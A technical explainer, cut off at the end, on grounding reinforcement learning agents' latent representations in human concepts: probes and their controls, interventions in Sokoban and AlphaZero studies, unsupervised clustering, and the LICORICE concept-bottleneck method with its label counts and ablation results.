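# Grounding the Latent Representations of Reinforcement Learning Agents in Human Concepts

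## What does it mean to ground an agent's latent representation in human concepts?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Whatever the agent acts on is called its environment. In most current work, the agent is a neural network. It converts each observation into a vector of unlabeled numbers, the latent representation, and uses it to choose an action. Grounding links those numbers to words people already use, so that they indicate "the door is open" exactly when it is. If a robot is standing in front of an open door and the readout is "door open: no", a person knows what has gone wrong and may be able to correct it.

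### The agent and its gridworld

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, defines the standard terms. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. An observation is what the agent receives of that state, which may be incomplete. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on its observations. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor below 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

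A small gridworld serves as the example throughout. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in one room, where a key lies on the floor, and has to reach a green square in the other. Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the environment's documentation, lists five actions that have an effect: turn left, turn right, step forward, pick up, and toggle the door. The reward depends only on whether the agent reaches the green square and how many steps it takes, with no term for the key or the door. It is 0 if the agent fails and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) if it succeeds, so an agent that uses a fifth of its allowed steps earns 0.82.

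The state here consists of the agent's position and direction, the key's position, the door's position, and whether the door is open. Researchers who want a more realistic problem give the agent an image instead. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) does this with images in which a closed door is a solid yellow cell and an open door may not be visible. An encoder turns the pixels into a vector. In *LICORICE*, the encoder has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. The vector is the latent representation, and each number in it is a latent variable. Further layers turn the vector into a choice of action.

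An engineer who prints out the vector learns very little from it. The same is true of the features in a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* that the usual training of such models does nothing to give their features a human-readable meaning. Their design, which they tried on a similar two-room grid, shows roughly what a fully grounded representation looks like. It represents a state as a list of truth values between 0 and 1, one for each concept in each cell.

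### Concepts, labels and the two halves of grounding

A concept is a property of the environment that people have a word for and can label. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines it more precisely as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects, where the objects are all those for which every sentence is true, and the sentences are all those that are true of every object. An object's membership in the set is then 1 or 0, or a probability if it is uncertain. In the gridworld, the objects are single frames, and "the door is open" is true of some of them. Ye and colleagues use twelve concepts for this environment, covering the positions of the agent, key and door, the agent's direction, whether the door is open, and whether the agent can move right, down, left or up.

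A concept label is an annotation that gives the true value of a concept in one observation. With enough labels, it is easy to find latent variables that agree with a word most of the time, but the "when, and only when" condition is stricter. Suppose a variable is high whenever the key is missing from the floor. The agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, so the variable is high in every frame where the door is open. This meets the "when" half of the condition, but the variable is also high while the agent carries the key to the closed door, which violates the "only when" half. A set of labels with few frames from that walk will hardly reveal this error. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate the same failure with Latin. Translating "red" as *rubrum* picks out the same objects, but translating it as *unum* ("one") does not, even though a red figure 1 satisfies both words.

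### Is the concept there, and does the agent use it?

Saying that an agent "knows" the door is open can mean that its latent vector contains this information, that the information has its own variable, or that the agent uses it when it acts. Some of these can be true while others are false, even for the same agent and concept.

Training an agent on reward may not teach it to represent the state of its task. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with small hidden machines whose state depends on the symbols emitted so far. One of them tracks whether the number of 1s is even. The agent chooses about half the symbols and earns a reward if the machine finishes in the right state. Allchin then trained a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from the activations of a frozen network. The networks could represent the state when supervised directly. After training on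 reward, though, the probe failed on 86 of 103 machines from one family, in which no symbol sends two different states to the same successor. In most of these failures the agent also earned little reward, and agents rarely earned high reward without representing the state. Allchin also describes the opposite case, an agent that encodes the state but still controls poorly. The picture version of the gridworld is easier because the door's condition is visible on the screen. An agent that has to remember a door now out of view is much closer to Allchin's setting.

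A latent vector may contain information about a concept that was already easy to get from the raw input. For example, the number of yellow pixels is a good indicator of whether the door is shut, so finding that information in the latent vector is little evidence that the encoder has learned much. For this reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, call an internal model of the world "learned" only if no comparably simple function of the raw input gives the same result.

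A network's latent representation can hold a concept that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues show that this is logically possible with a latent vector in two parts, where one part holds the concept and the later layers read only the other. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found something similar in language models. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from word vectors that the networks started with. A gridworld agent starts with no such vectors, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the agent's latent representation can still hold information that it doesn't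 use.

To show that an agent uses the information in its latent representation, someone has to change that information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tests this in a navigation task on agents with memory. Agents given a copy of a well-adapted memory state typically converged in about 50 steps, compared with about 250 without it. Scrambling the latent dimensions most correlated with the task brought the number back to about 250, while the uncorrelated dimensions did not matter.

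### A rotation that leaves the return unchanged

Separation, the question of whether a concept has a variable of its own, needs a little arithmetic. Take two facts about the gridworld and code each as +1 or −1. Let D be +1 if the door is open and −1 if it is shut. Let H be +1 if the agent is in the top half of the grid and −1 if it is in the bottom half. One encoder outputs D and H. Another outputs the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

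u = (D + H)/√2 and v = (D − H)/√2

| Situation | D | H | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, agent in top half | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Door open, agent in bottom half | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Door shut, agent in top half | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Door shut, agent in bottom half | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The rotation loses no information, because D = (u + v)/√2. Suppose the next layer computes aD + bH to help choose an action. With the rotated encoder, it can get the same number in every situation by putting a weight of (a + b)/√2 on u and (a − b)/√2 on v, so the agent takes the same actions and earns the same return. The common penalty on large weights is also unchanged, because the squares of the new weights still add up to a² + b². Training the network to predict the next state doesn't favor D and H over u and v either, because both pairs predict it equally well.

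For a person, the two encoders are very different. The variable u is 0 in one situation where the door is open and in another where it is shut, so no threshold on u can separate open from shut. Editing u can also change the agent's position along with the door. If the door is shut and the agent is in the bottom half, raising u from −1.41 to 1.41 with v fixed gives a vector that describes an open door and an agent in the top half. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for a robot that has to slide a cup to the left while a knife stays where it is. If one latent variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can shift the knife.

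Zheng and colleagues also explain that if the true variables follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the rotated ones follow exactly the same distribution, so no test that looks only at the distribution of latent values can detect the rotation. Ruling it out requires further assumptions or data. Identifiability is a guarantee that the data determine the variables, up to stated ambiguities such as their order and sign.

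This argument shows that reward favours neither mixing D and H nor keeping them apart. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions to each unit separately, which breaks the exact symmetry and can favour some axes over others. But only a handful of rotations in a continuum keep D and H apart, and training for reward does not particularly favour those.

### Why labels are scarce

If every frame had a true label, grounding an agent would only require training a layer of named variables. But Ye and colleagues say that an agent often meets millions or billions of states in training. On the gridworld, an earlier method that needs concept values throughout training used 4 million labels, while theirs used 300. Each label covers one frame and gives the values of all twelve concepts. At five seconds a frame, labeling 4 million frames would take an annotator over 5,500 hours. A simulator can supply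 the labels automatically because the program that draws each frame holds the state, but a camera on a car has no such program.

The annotator also can't label only one batch at the start. An untrained agent wanders near its starting point and rarely opens the door, so almost all early frames show the door shut. As the policy improves, the agent reaches the second room and encounters situations that the early labels never covered. Researchers therefore prefer to label on-policy data, meaning observations collected by running the agent's current policy. Successive frames are also nearly identical, so a hundred labels from one walk across the room provide far less information than a hundred labels from different episodes.

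### Spurious correlations and causal variables

The missing key is an example of a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a concept and another feature that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives the example of a model that learns "cow" from Swiss photographs and associates the word with mountains. Information about such a correlated feature inside a learned concept is called concept leakage.

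A causal variable is a factor of the environment that has its own mechanism and that an intervention can change. The door's condition is a causal variable, since toggling the door changes it and nothing else in the grid. Fokkema and colleagues write an observation as X = f(G) + ε, where G is the causal variables, ε is noise, and f is the mixing function, which in the gridworld is the program that draws the picture. Some concepts are not causal variables. For example, whether the agent can move right follows from its position and what is in the next cell, so an intervention can't change it without changing one of those.

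An intervention sets or disturbs one variable from outside to see what changes. *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the policy itself as an intervention on the action. Changing the policy changes how likely each next state is, but not the rule that maps a state and an action to the next state. So the link between a missing key and an open door depends on how the agent behaves, but toggling the door with the key in hand opens it under any policy.

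### How to measure success

For a concept with distinct values, concept error is the share of observations in which the predicted value is wrong. For a continuous concept, it is the mean squared error. A low error can be misleading because if the door is shut in 90% of frames, a model that always predicts "shut" has an error of only 0.10. Allchin corrects for this by reporting (accuracy − m)/(1 − m), where m is the accuracy of always predicting the most common value, which gives this model a score of 0.

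R² measures how well a learned variable accounts for the variation in a true one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared error of always guessing the mean, so a perfect fit scores 1 and a fit worse than guessing the mean scores below 0. The score depends on which learned variables are used for the prediction. In the rotated example, if D and H are independent and balanced, R² for the door is 1 from u and v together but only 0.5 from u alone. Zheng and colleagues therefore report separately how well the whole vector predicts the true variables and how well single variables match them one to one.

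Permutation error is the share of variables matched to the wrong concept. Fokkema and colleagues compute it as (1/d) Σ 1{π̃(i) ≠ π(i)}, where d is the number of variables, π is the true matching and π̃ is the estimated one. Since a mistake involves at least two variables, the smallest error above zero is 2/d. Random matching gets all but one variable wrong on average, so its average error for ten variables is 0.9. Even when the matching is correct, the predicted values can be poor, so R² is still needed as well.

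Return measures how well an agent performs the task, and it too needs a reference point. In Allchin's even-or-odd task, random play earns 67% of the best achievable return. Ye and colleagues divide each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true concept values. Return is also a poor measure of grounding. In Ye and colleagues' gridworld, an agent that received 300 labels at random points in training reached 89% of the reference return but got 27% of its concept values wrong.

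## How can concepts be read from an agent that is already trained?

An engineer can train a probe on a trained agent's activations without changing the agent. This works for any concept that someone can label, including one that nobody thought of during training. Most of the difficulty is in working out what a good score means, since the probe itself is easy to fit.

### Fitting a probe

Take the gridworld agent and the concept "the door is open". The engineer freezes the agent's weights, lets it play some episodes, and saves the latent vector z for each frame along with a label of 1 or 0. The probe is usually linear. It multiplies each latent variable by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and squashes the sum into a probability:

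p(open) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The engineer fits the probe by choosing w and b so that these probabilities match the labels. A concept with several values, such as the agent's direction, gets one weight vector per value, and the probe predicts the value with the highest sum. The engineer then measures accuracy on held-out frames. These should come from separate episodes, because a probe that has memorized one frame will also classify neighbouring frames correctly.

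A linear probe can recover a concept that has no variable of its own. In the rotated encoder, equal weights on u and v give the door's condition exactly, so a probe can score perfectly even when concepts are thoroughly mixed across the variables.

A small neural network can serve as the probe instead. It may pick up concepts that a linear probe misses, but it may also learn to compute the concept itself rather than read it from the agent's representation. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes researchers as divided between those who keep their probes simple to avoid this problem and those who have evidence that language models encode complex concepts nonlinearly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) notes that a network can't add information to its input, but its layers can make information easy to get for a reader with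 limited abilities. The probe is that reader, so the choice of probe determines which information counts as easy to get.

### Controls

Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on the raw observation shows how much the encoder has contributed, which may be very little for the yellow door. Comparing it with a probe on an untrained copy of the network shows whether training mattered. The untrained copy can be a harder baseline to beat than the pixels, because even random layers can turn an image into a larger set of features for the probe to use.

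Training a probe on random labels helps show how much of its accuracy comes from its own ability to learn labels. Jin and Rinard cite earlier work in which probes learned random labels about as accurately as real ones on certain tasks. The labels must be random but repeatable. For example, one could flip a coin once for each grid cell and give every frame the label of the cell the agent is in. If each frame had its own coin flip, no probe could beat chance on new frames, so the control would be useless.

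Jin and Rinard propose a stricter comparison. Their language model had learned from programs that steer a robot around an 8×8 grid, with only the first and last grids shown. They trained one probe to read the grids in between from the network, and a second, as a baseline, to read the grids that would result if the commands meant something else. If the real grids are easier to read than the fictitious ones, the first probe's success is partly due to the model's training on the real rules, provided the fictitious grids are not harder to read in general. Jin and Rinard found that their model had learned to represent the intermediate states. The test doesn't require a second language model, but it does require knowing the rules well enough to write down an alternative, which is easy for a gridworld but hard for a real setting such as a street.

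### Treating the weights as a direction

A concept activation vector is a probe's weight vector w, treated as a direction in latent space. It points from frames without the concept toward frames with it. An engineer can nudge the latent vector along this direction and measure how fast the agent's output changes.

In the rotated encoder, the direction for the door is (1, 1)/√2. If the next layer again computes aD + bH, its output changes along this direction at rate a, the weight it gives to the door. The rate would be 0 for a layer that ignores the door. Moving along this direction also fixes the editing problem from the earlier example. With the door shut and the agent in the bottom half, (u, v) is (−1.41, 0). Moving two units along the door's direction gives (0, 1.41), which represents an open door with the agent still in the bottom half. This only works if w points along D alone, and a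 probe fitted to frames in which the door and another feature change together may point between the directions for the two features.

Other methods look for concepts in single neurons. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from simple yes/no functions of the state, combines them with logical operations, and looks for the combination that best matches when a neuron is active. This approach could correctly describe a high value of u in the rotated encoder as "the door is open and the agent is in the top half", a combination few people would have thought to look for.

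Researchers can also find directions first and look for their meanings later. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) did this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, without using concept labels. The study kept directions that another AI agent could learn from and that differed from what human games contain. Because these concepts had no names, the study presented them to four of the world's top grandmasters through puzzles.

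### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good subject for probing because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or labels, and because many human chess concepts already exist as code. McGrath and colleagues took concept values, such as scores for king safety and mobility, from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They added 116 functions of their own, including one that checks whether a player still has both bishops.

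The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, the team trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions. For yes/no concepts, they used at least 50,363 positions, half of them labeled "yes". AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, and each outputs 16,384 numbers. A probe with that many weights can easily overfit, so the team minimized squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. They repeated this for each block and for many training checkpoints.

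Before 16,000 training steps, probes on the tenth block or later predicted Stockfish's overall score very poorly. From 64,000 steps onward, their R² was above 0.75. The positions and the fitting procedure stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the network. A second training run gave similar results.

How easily a concept could be read also depended on the block. Whether the opponent threatens checkmate became steadily easier to read from one block to the next. Stockfish's score for threats was easiest to read in an early block and became much harder to read after that, so someone who probed only the last block could conclude that AlphaZero never computes it. Several pawn concepts scored poorly in every block, but a failed probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Pawns are numerous and spread over the board, and the penalty on weights works against any concept that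 a network stores in many places.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe and Stockfish disagreed most about the overall score. In all twelve of these positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to anticipate the outcome. The network seems to have something close to the human-written concept but not identical to it, which would explain the probe's R² of 0.75.

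### Testing use with an intervention

Even a perfect probe score wouldn't show whether the agent uses the concept, as Ravichander and colleagues illustrated with their experiment on verb tense. McGrath and colleagues also say that their probes can't distinguish a concept from something that reliably occurs with it.

Changing an agent's activations is a direct test of whether it uses the information a probe finds in them. Suppose the gridworld agent has the key and faces the shut door, which it would normally toggle. The engineer adds the door direction to the latent vector so that the probe now classifies the door as open, but doesn't change the image the agent receives. An agent that relies on this information should step forward. If it still toggles the door, it may be ignoring the information, the direction may be wrong, or the change may be too small. A random vector of the same length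 is the natural control, since any large disturbance might change the action.

Some concepts are hard to change in a chess position without changing others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king, where moving the queen out of danger would expose the king to check. Editing the network's activations avoids the need to construct an altered position, but it can put the network in a state it never reaches in play, and the later layers may then produce meaningless results.

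### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both halves of this procedure to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. The agent has three layers of memory, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. It has no separate world model.

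The two concepts describe what the agent will do at each square. One gives the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never". The labels come from the rest of the recorded episode, since no annotator could infer them from a single frame. Bush and colleagues ran the agent for 3,000 episodes, which gave 106,600 labelled transitions for training, and tested on 1,000 episodes from other levels. The simplest probe takes only the 32 numbers at one square as input and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible values.

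Because most squares are "never" squares, Bush and colleagues measured the probes by F1 score instead of accuracy. For "left", the F1 score combines the share of a probe's "left" answers that are right with the share of true "left" squares it finds. They averaged the score over the five values. Probes on the third layer scored about 0.85 for the agent's movements and 0.87 for the boxes, while the same kind of probe on the raw observation scored 0.23 and 0.25. For both concepts, the raw-observation probe scored 0 on three of the four directions, which is unsurprising, since one square of the board contains little hint of where the agent will go. When this baseline was given a 3×3 patch, its F1 scores on the individual directions rose to about 0.33 to 0.42, compared with 0.87 or more for probes given the same patch of the third layer.

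For the intervention, the team built 200 levels of each of two types, using 25 designs per type plus their reflections and rotations. In these levels, either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The team added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to a square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

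| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's route. Perhaps some of them disrupt the short route enough to make the agent try the other. The clearest comparison is for the box's route in the third layer, at 80.6% against 4.1% for the random vectors.

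When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plan that the probes decoded became more accurate with each round of computation. During training, the agent began to benefit from such waiting at about the time its plan became decodable. Together with the interventions, these timing results are strong evidence that this agent uses these representations to plan. However, the agent received a symbolic description of the board rather than an image, so we can infer little about how well an encoder that starts from pixels would preserve the same concepts.

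### What a probe licenses

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn this reasoning into a general demand. Their argument is about language models but also applies to trained agents. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates three types of question: whether A goes together with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been. Evidence that answers one type of question does not settle the next.

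A probe answers only the first type of question. It can show that the door's condition is decodable from a layer, but showing that the agent uses this information requires an intervention. Explaining a single case, such as saying that the agent toggled just now because it took the door to be shut, requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported.

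They also warn against concluding too much from a successful intervention. It shows that changing a direction can change behaviour, but the direction may move several concepts at once, and other directions may work equally well. The Sokoban study does fairly well by this standard. Its vectors, fitted on ordinary levels, still worked in specially built ones, so they were not specific to the boards used for fitting. To show that the agent needs these representations, researchers would have to remove them and check whether planning fails.

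If two concepts always change together in the data, probing on that data cannot separate them, and the probe may fail when one changes without the other. Joshi and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which variations their data contain and which interventions they tried. They discuss the opposing view that a method needs only to succeed on well-chosen practical tests, and reply that such success generalizes only if the tests have ruled out other explanations that would fail elsewhere.

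How much of this an engineer needs depends on the purpose. A "door open" warning light has to be right in the conditions where people rely on it, whether or not the agent uses the same information. Editing the agent's latent vector can correct its behavior only if the agent does use that information.

### Prism and unnamed clusters

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) starts without concept labels. After training an agent to play Go on a 7×7 board, Pravetz grouped the agent's latent vectors into 64 clusters by similarity and called each cluster a concept. A new policy then learned to play with only the current cluster's number as input.

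To test whether the clusters matter, Pravetz took 500 board positions and replaced the cluster number in each with five alternatives. This intervention changed the chosen move in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. But the cluster number is the new policy's only input, so nothing else could have determined the move. The figure measures how often different clusters lead to different moves. It does not show that the original agent, which had the full latent vector, used these categories to choose its moves.

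Another experiment replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a given cluster was active. The most common cluster covered 33.0% of positions, and disrupting it lowered the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Disrupting one that covered 15.4% lowered the win rate to 51.8%. How often a concept is active is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters and whether to label it. In the gridworld, the agent faces the locked door in only a few frames per episode, but its success depends on them.

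The same procedure failed on Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on where the ball is heading, which clusters of still frames don't capture. A high win rate doesn't guarantee meaningful clusters. One Go agent's positions all fell into a single cluster during play, yet its cluster-only policy won 98% of its games.

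### Distilling a policy into concepts

Distillation trains a new policy, the student, to copy a trained one, the teacher. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) applies distillation to concepts. In the general form of this method, the engineer runs the teacher, records its action in each state, and then fits a student that takes concept values as input instead of the full latent vector. Training minimizes −Σ π_T(a) log π_S(a), summed over actions and averaged over states, where π_T(a) and π_S(a) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for action a.

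The teacher supplies the action labels, but the concept values must come from another source, such as a probe or a labelled dataset. The result is a concept bottleneck policy, except that the concepts are added after the original training instead of during it.

The engineer gets an explanation of the student. It applies to the teacher only as far as the two agree, and they can agree on every recorded action for different reasons. The student also needs a sufficient set of concepts. If the gridworld student's concepts don't include the agent's direction, it can't determine whether to turn or step forward, and more data won't help. The Breakout failure was of this type, since Pravetz trained those policies by imitation.

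### Explaining a policy by disturbing it

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) look for what in an agent's behaviour determines its return, without examining the latent vector. They add a small random shift to every action before the environment receives it, and record the states, actions and total reward Y of each episode. They then learn a single summary variable Z, computed from the states and actions, and a rule that converts the shifts into a change in Z. The resulting small model has the form Y = αZ + noise.

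A summary is good if it gives the same distribution of Z and Y whether we shift the real actions and summarize the resulting episode, or convert the shifts first and apply the result to Z in the small model. If shifting the first action changes the return but shifting the second does not, the conversion rule must give all the weight to the first action's shift.

Kekić and colleagues prove that if a perfect summary exists, it is unique up to scale and a constant. The proof assumes that noise enters the system additively, that its distribution meets a technical condition, and that α is not zero. Ordinary clustering lacks this kind of identifiability guarantee. Pravetz's clusters, for instance, changed considerably with a different random seed. On a pendulum and a table-tennis robot, the method revealed biases and failure modes in trained policies. Its shifts suit continuous actions like these,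 but "turn left plus 0.1" has no meaning in the gridworld, where one would have to swap actions at random instead.

### What the labels cost

At five seconds per label, an annotator would need about 139 hours to produce 100,000 labels for one chess concept. McGrath and colleagues avoided this work by computing every value with a program, and the Sokoban labels came from recorded play. Because the labels were so easy to produce, neither team had much reason to use fewer, so their counts are not minimums. A probe with 160 weights should need far fewer examples than one with 16,384, provided the examples are varied.

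Prism's clusters and the causal reductions use no concept labels, but their results come without names. A person has to examine what a cluster contains, or which states and actions carry weight in Z, and choose a name. There may be no suitable name, and with Prism the naming must be repeated whenever a new run of the algorithm produces different clusters.

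## How many labels does it take to train an agent that acts through named concepts?

A probe may find concepts in an agent that the agent doesn't use when it acts. An engineer can avoid this problem by building the concepts into the agent before training, so that it can act only on them. In experiments with five environments, this took between 300 and 5,000 labelled frames instead of millions, because the algorithm carefully selected which frames to label rather than requiring a label for every frame the agent saw.

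### The concept bottleneck policy

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which all information must pass before the agent chooses an action. It splits the policy into two functions:

π(s) = f(g(s))

The concept predictor g turns the image s into concept values, and f turns those values into an action. In the gridworld, f receives twelve values, such as the agent's direction and whether the door is open, and does not receive the image. Ye and colleagues build g from the convolutional encoder plus one linear classifier per concept, and f from two layers of 64 units. For each concept, f gets only the most likely value. If it got g's probabilities instead, the difference between 0.93 and 0.97 for "door open" could carry information about something else.

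Such an agent can still ignore a concept, because f may give it no weight. But f receives only the concept values, so a person who overwrites one changes the input to the decision. The architecture doesn't ensure that each value matches its concept's name. Only labels can prevent g from outputting "door open" whenever the key is missing.

### Why joint training needs a label for every frame

Earlier work trained f and g together on a single loss:

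L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ_C L_C(θ)

θ stands for all the weights in both functions. The reinforcement learning loss L_RL pushes the policy toward actions that earned more reward. The concept loss L_C measures how far g's outputs are from the labels, using cross-entropy for discrete concepts and squared error for continuous ones. The coefficient λ_C scales the concept loss.

The reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments, PPO, collects a batch of frames with the current policy, trains on it for a few passes, then discards it and collects another. If every frame contributes to the concept loss, every frame needs a label, so the label count equals the number of training steps. The joint method therefore needed 4 million labels in the gridworld and 15 million in the video game Boxing.

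Another drawback of joint training is that the reinforcement learning loss also adjusts g, so it can change what a concept represents if that earns more reward. Training g and f separately prevents this and lets f train for millions of steps without using any labels.

### How LICORICE spends 300 labels

LICORICE, which Ye and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, trains the two functions in turn. In the gridworld it has 300 labels, split evenly between two iterations. Each iteration has five steps:

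1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps each frame with a probability of 0.1 until it has 1,500 candidates. This takes about 15,000 moves.
2. The algorithm trains an ensemble of five concept predictors from scratch on the labels collected so far.
3. An annotator labels the 20 candidates on which the five predictors disagree most. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the annotator has labelled 150 frames.
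4. The algorithm trains g on all the labels so far, holding some back to detect overfitting, and then freezes it.
5. With g fixed, f trains by reinforcement learning. The resulting policy collects the candidates for the next iteration.

The policy is untrained in the first iteration, so half of the gridworld labels come from an agent that mostly wanders. That share is smaller in harder environments, which use four or five iterations.

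The random selection in step 1 thins out near-identical frames. Ye and colleagues measured the variety of the labelled frames as the average distance, in concept values, from each frame to its ten nearest neighbours. In the gridworld, this distance was 1.12 with thinning and 0.25 without. But thinning doesn't break correlations between concepts. If the key is missing whenever the door is open, that is also true in frames that are far apart.

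In complex environments, f can get stuck in behaviour it learned in the early iterations. For Boxing and Pong, Ye and colleagues therefore finish by training a new f from scratch, with a small penalty for departing from the old policy. The penalty keeps the frames the new agent sees similar to those the annotator has labelled.

### Choosing frames by vote

For a discrete concept, the disagreement score of a frame is

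α(s) = 1 − max_c (1/N) Σ_i [g_i(s) = c]

where N is the number of predictors, g_i(s) is the answer of predictor i, and the bracket equals 1 if that answer is c and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of votes that did not go to the most popular answer. Suppose three of the five predictors answer "open" and two answer "shut". The score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five answer "open", it is 0, and the annotator will probably never see the frame. With five votes, a yes/no concept can't score above 0.4, but the agent's direction can reach 0.6 if the votes split 2-1-1-1.

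For a continuous concept, the score is the variance of the predictions around their mean μ(s):

α(s) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_i (g_i(s) − μ(s))²

If the five predictors place a cart at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the mean is 0.3, the squared differences add up to 0.10, and the score is 0.10/4 = 0.025.

Ye and colleagues also tried an entropy-based score, which accounts for how the losing votes split. It made essentially no difference in the one environment where they compared the two. Both scores miss mistakes that all five predictors share. If the labels so far can't distinguish an open door from a missing key, the predictors may all pick the same wrong cue, and because they agree, those cases won't be chosen for labeling.

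### Return and concept error in five environments

The tests used images from five environments, including the DoorKey gridworld and the Atari games Boxing and Pong. In PixelCartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in DynamicObstacles, it crosses a 3×3 grid while avoiding two moving balls. As before, returns are shares of the reference return, which is what an agent earns using the true concept values.

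| Environment | Concepts | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, joint training | Return, LICORICE | Concept error, LICORICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 4 | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 0.02 |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 0.05 |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 0.00 |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 0.05 |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 0.24 |

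The PixelCartPole error is a mean squared error, and in Boxing a position counts as correct if it is within five pixels. Joint training reached at least 97% of the reference return in every environment, with concept errors of 0.01 or less. So LICORICE does almost as well as joint training except in Pong, where its concept errors are clearly higher.

At five seconds a frame, 300 labels take 25 minutes and 5,000 take about seven hours. Those times don't include the work of finding out how many labels are needed. Ye and colleagues raised the number of labels until the agent reached 99% of the reference return, and in Pong until the concept error fell below 0.25. They also chose the number of iterations for each number of labels by comparing results. An engineer who relies on a human annotator would need extra labels to repeat that search, since measuring concept error takes labels too.

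Using too few labels does hurt performance. With 100 labels, the gridworld agent earned 77% of the reference return and got 26% of its concept values wrong. But how the labels are chosen matters as much as their number. An agent that used 300 labels on the first 300 frames it saw earned 46% of the reference return and got 46% of its concept values wrong.

In Pong, return is a poor measure of grounding. With 1,000 labels, the agent already earned 99% of the reference return, but 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these may be only slightly off, because most of Pong's concepts have well over a hundred possible values and only an exact match counts. f may also have learned to compensate for g's mistakes, since it trains on g's outputs and never receives the true values. Either way, an engineer who stopped labelling once the return levelled off would stop much too early to get accurate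 concept values.

### Which parts of the method matter

Ye and colleagues removed one component at a time in four of the environments. Each cell gives the return and the concept error.

| Version | PixelCartPole | DoorKey | DynamicObstacles | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100%, 0.02 | 99%, 0.05 | 99%, 0.00 | 100%, 0.05 |
| One iteration only | 53%, 0.08 | 99%, 0.09 | 100%, 0.00 | 98%, 0.14 |
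| No thinning | 97%, 0.03 | 78%, 0.20 | 98%, 0.00 | 100%, 0.04 |
| No voting | 91%, 0.02 | 82%, 0.16 | 58%, 0.00 | 99%, 0.09 |

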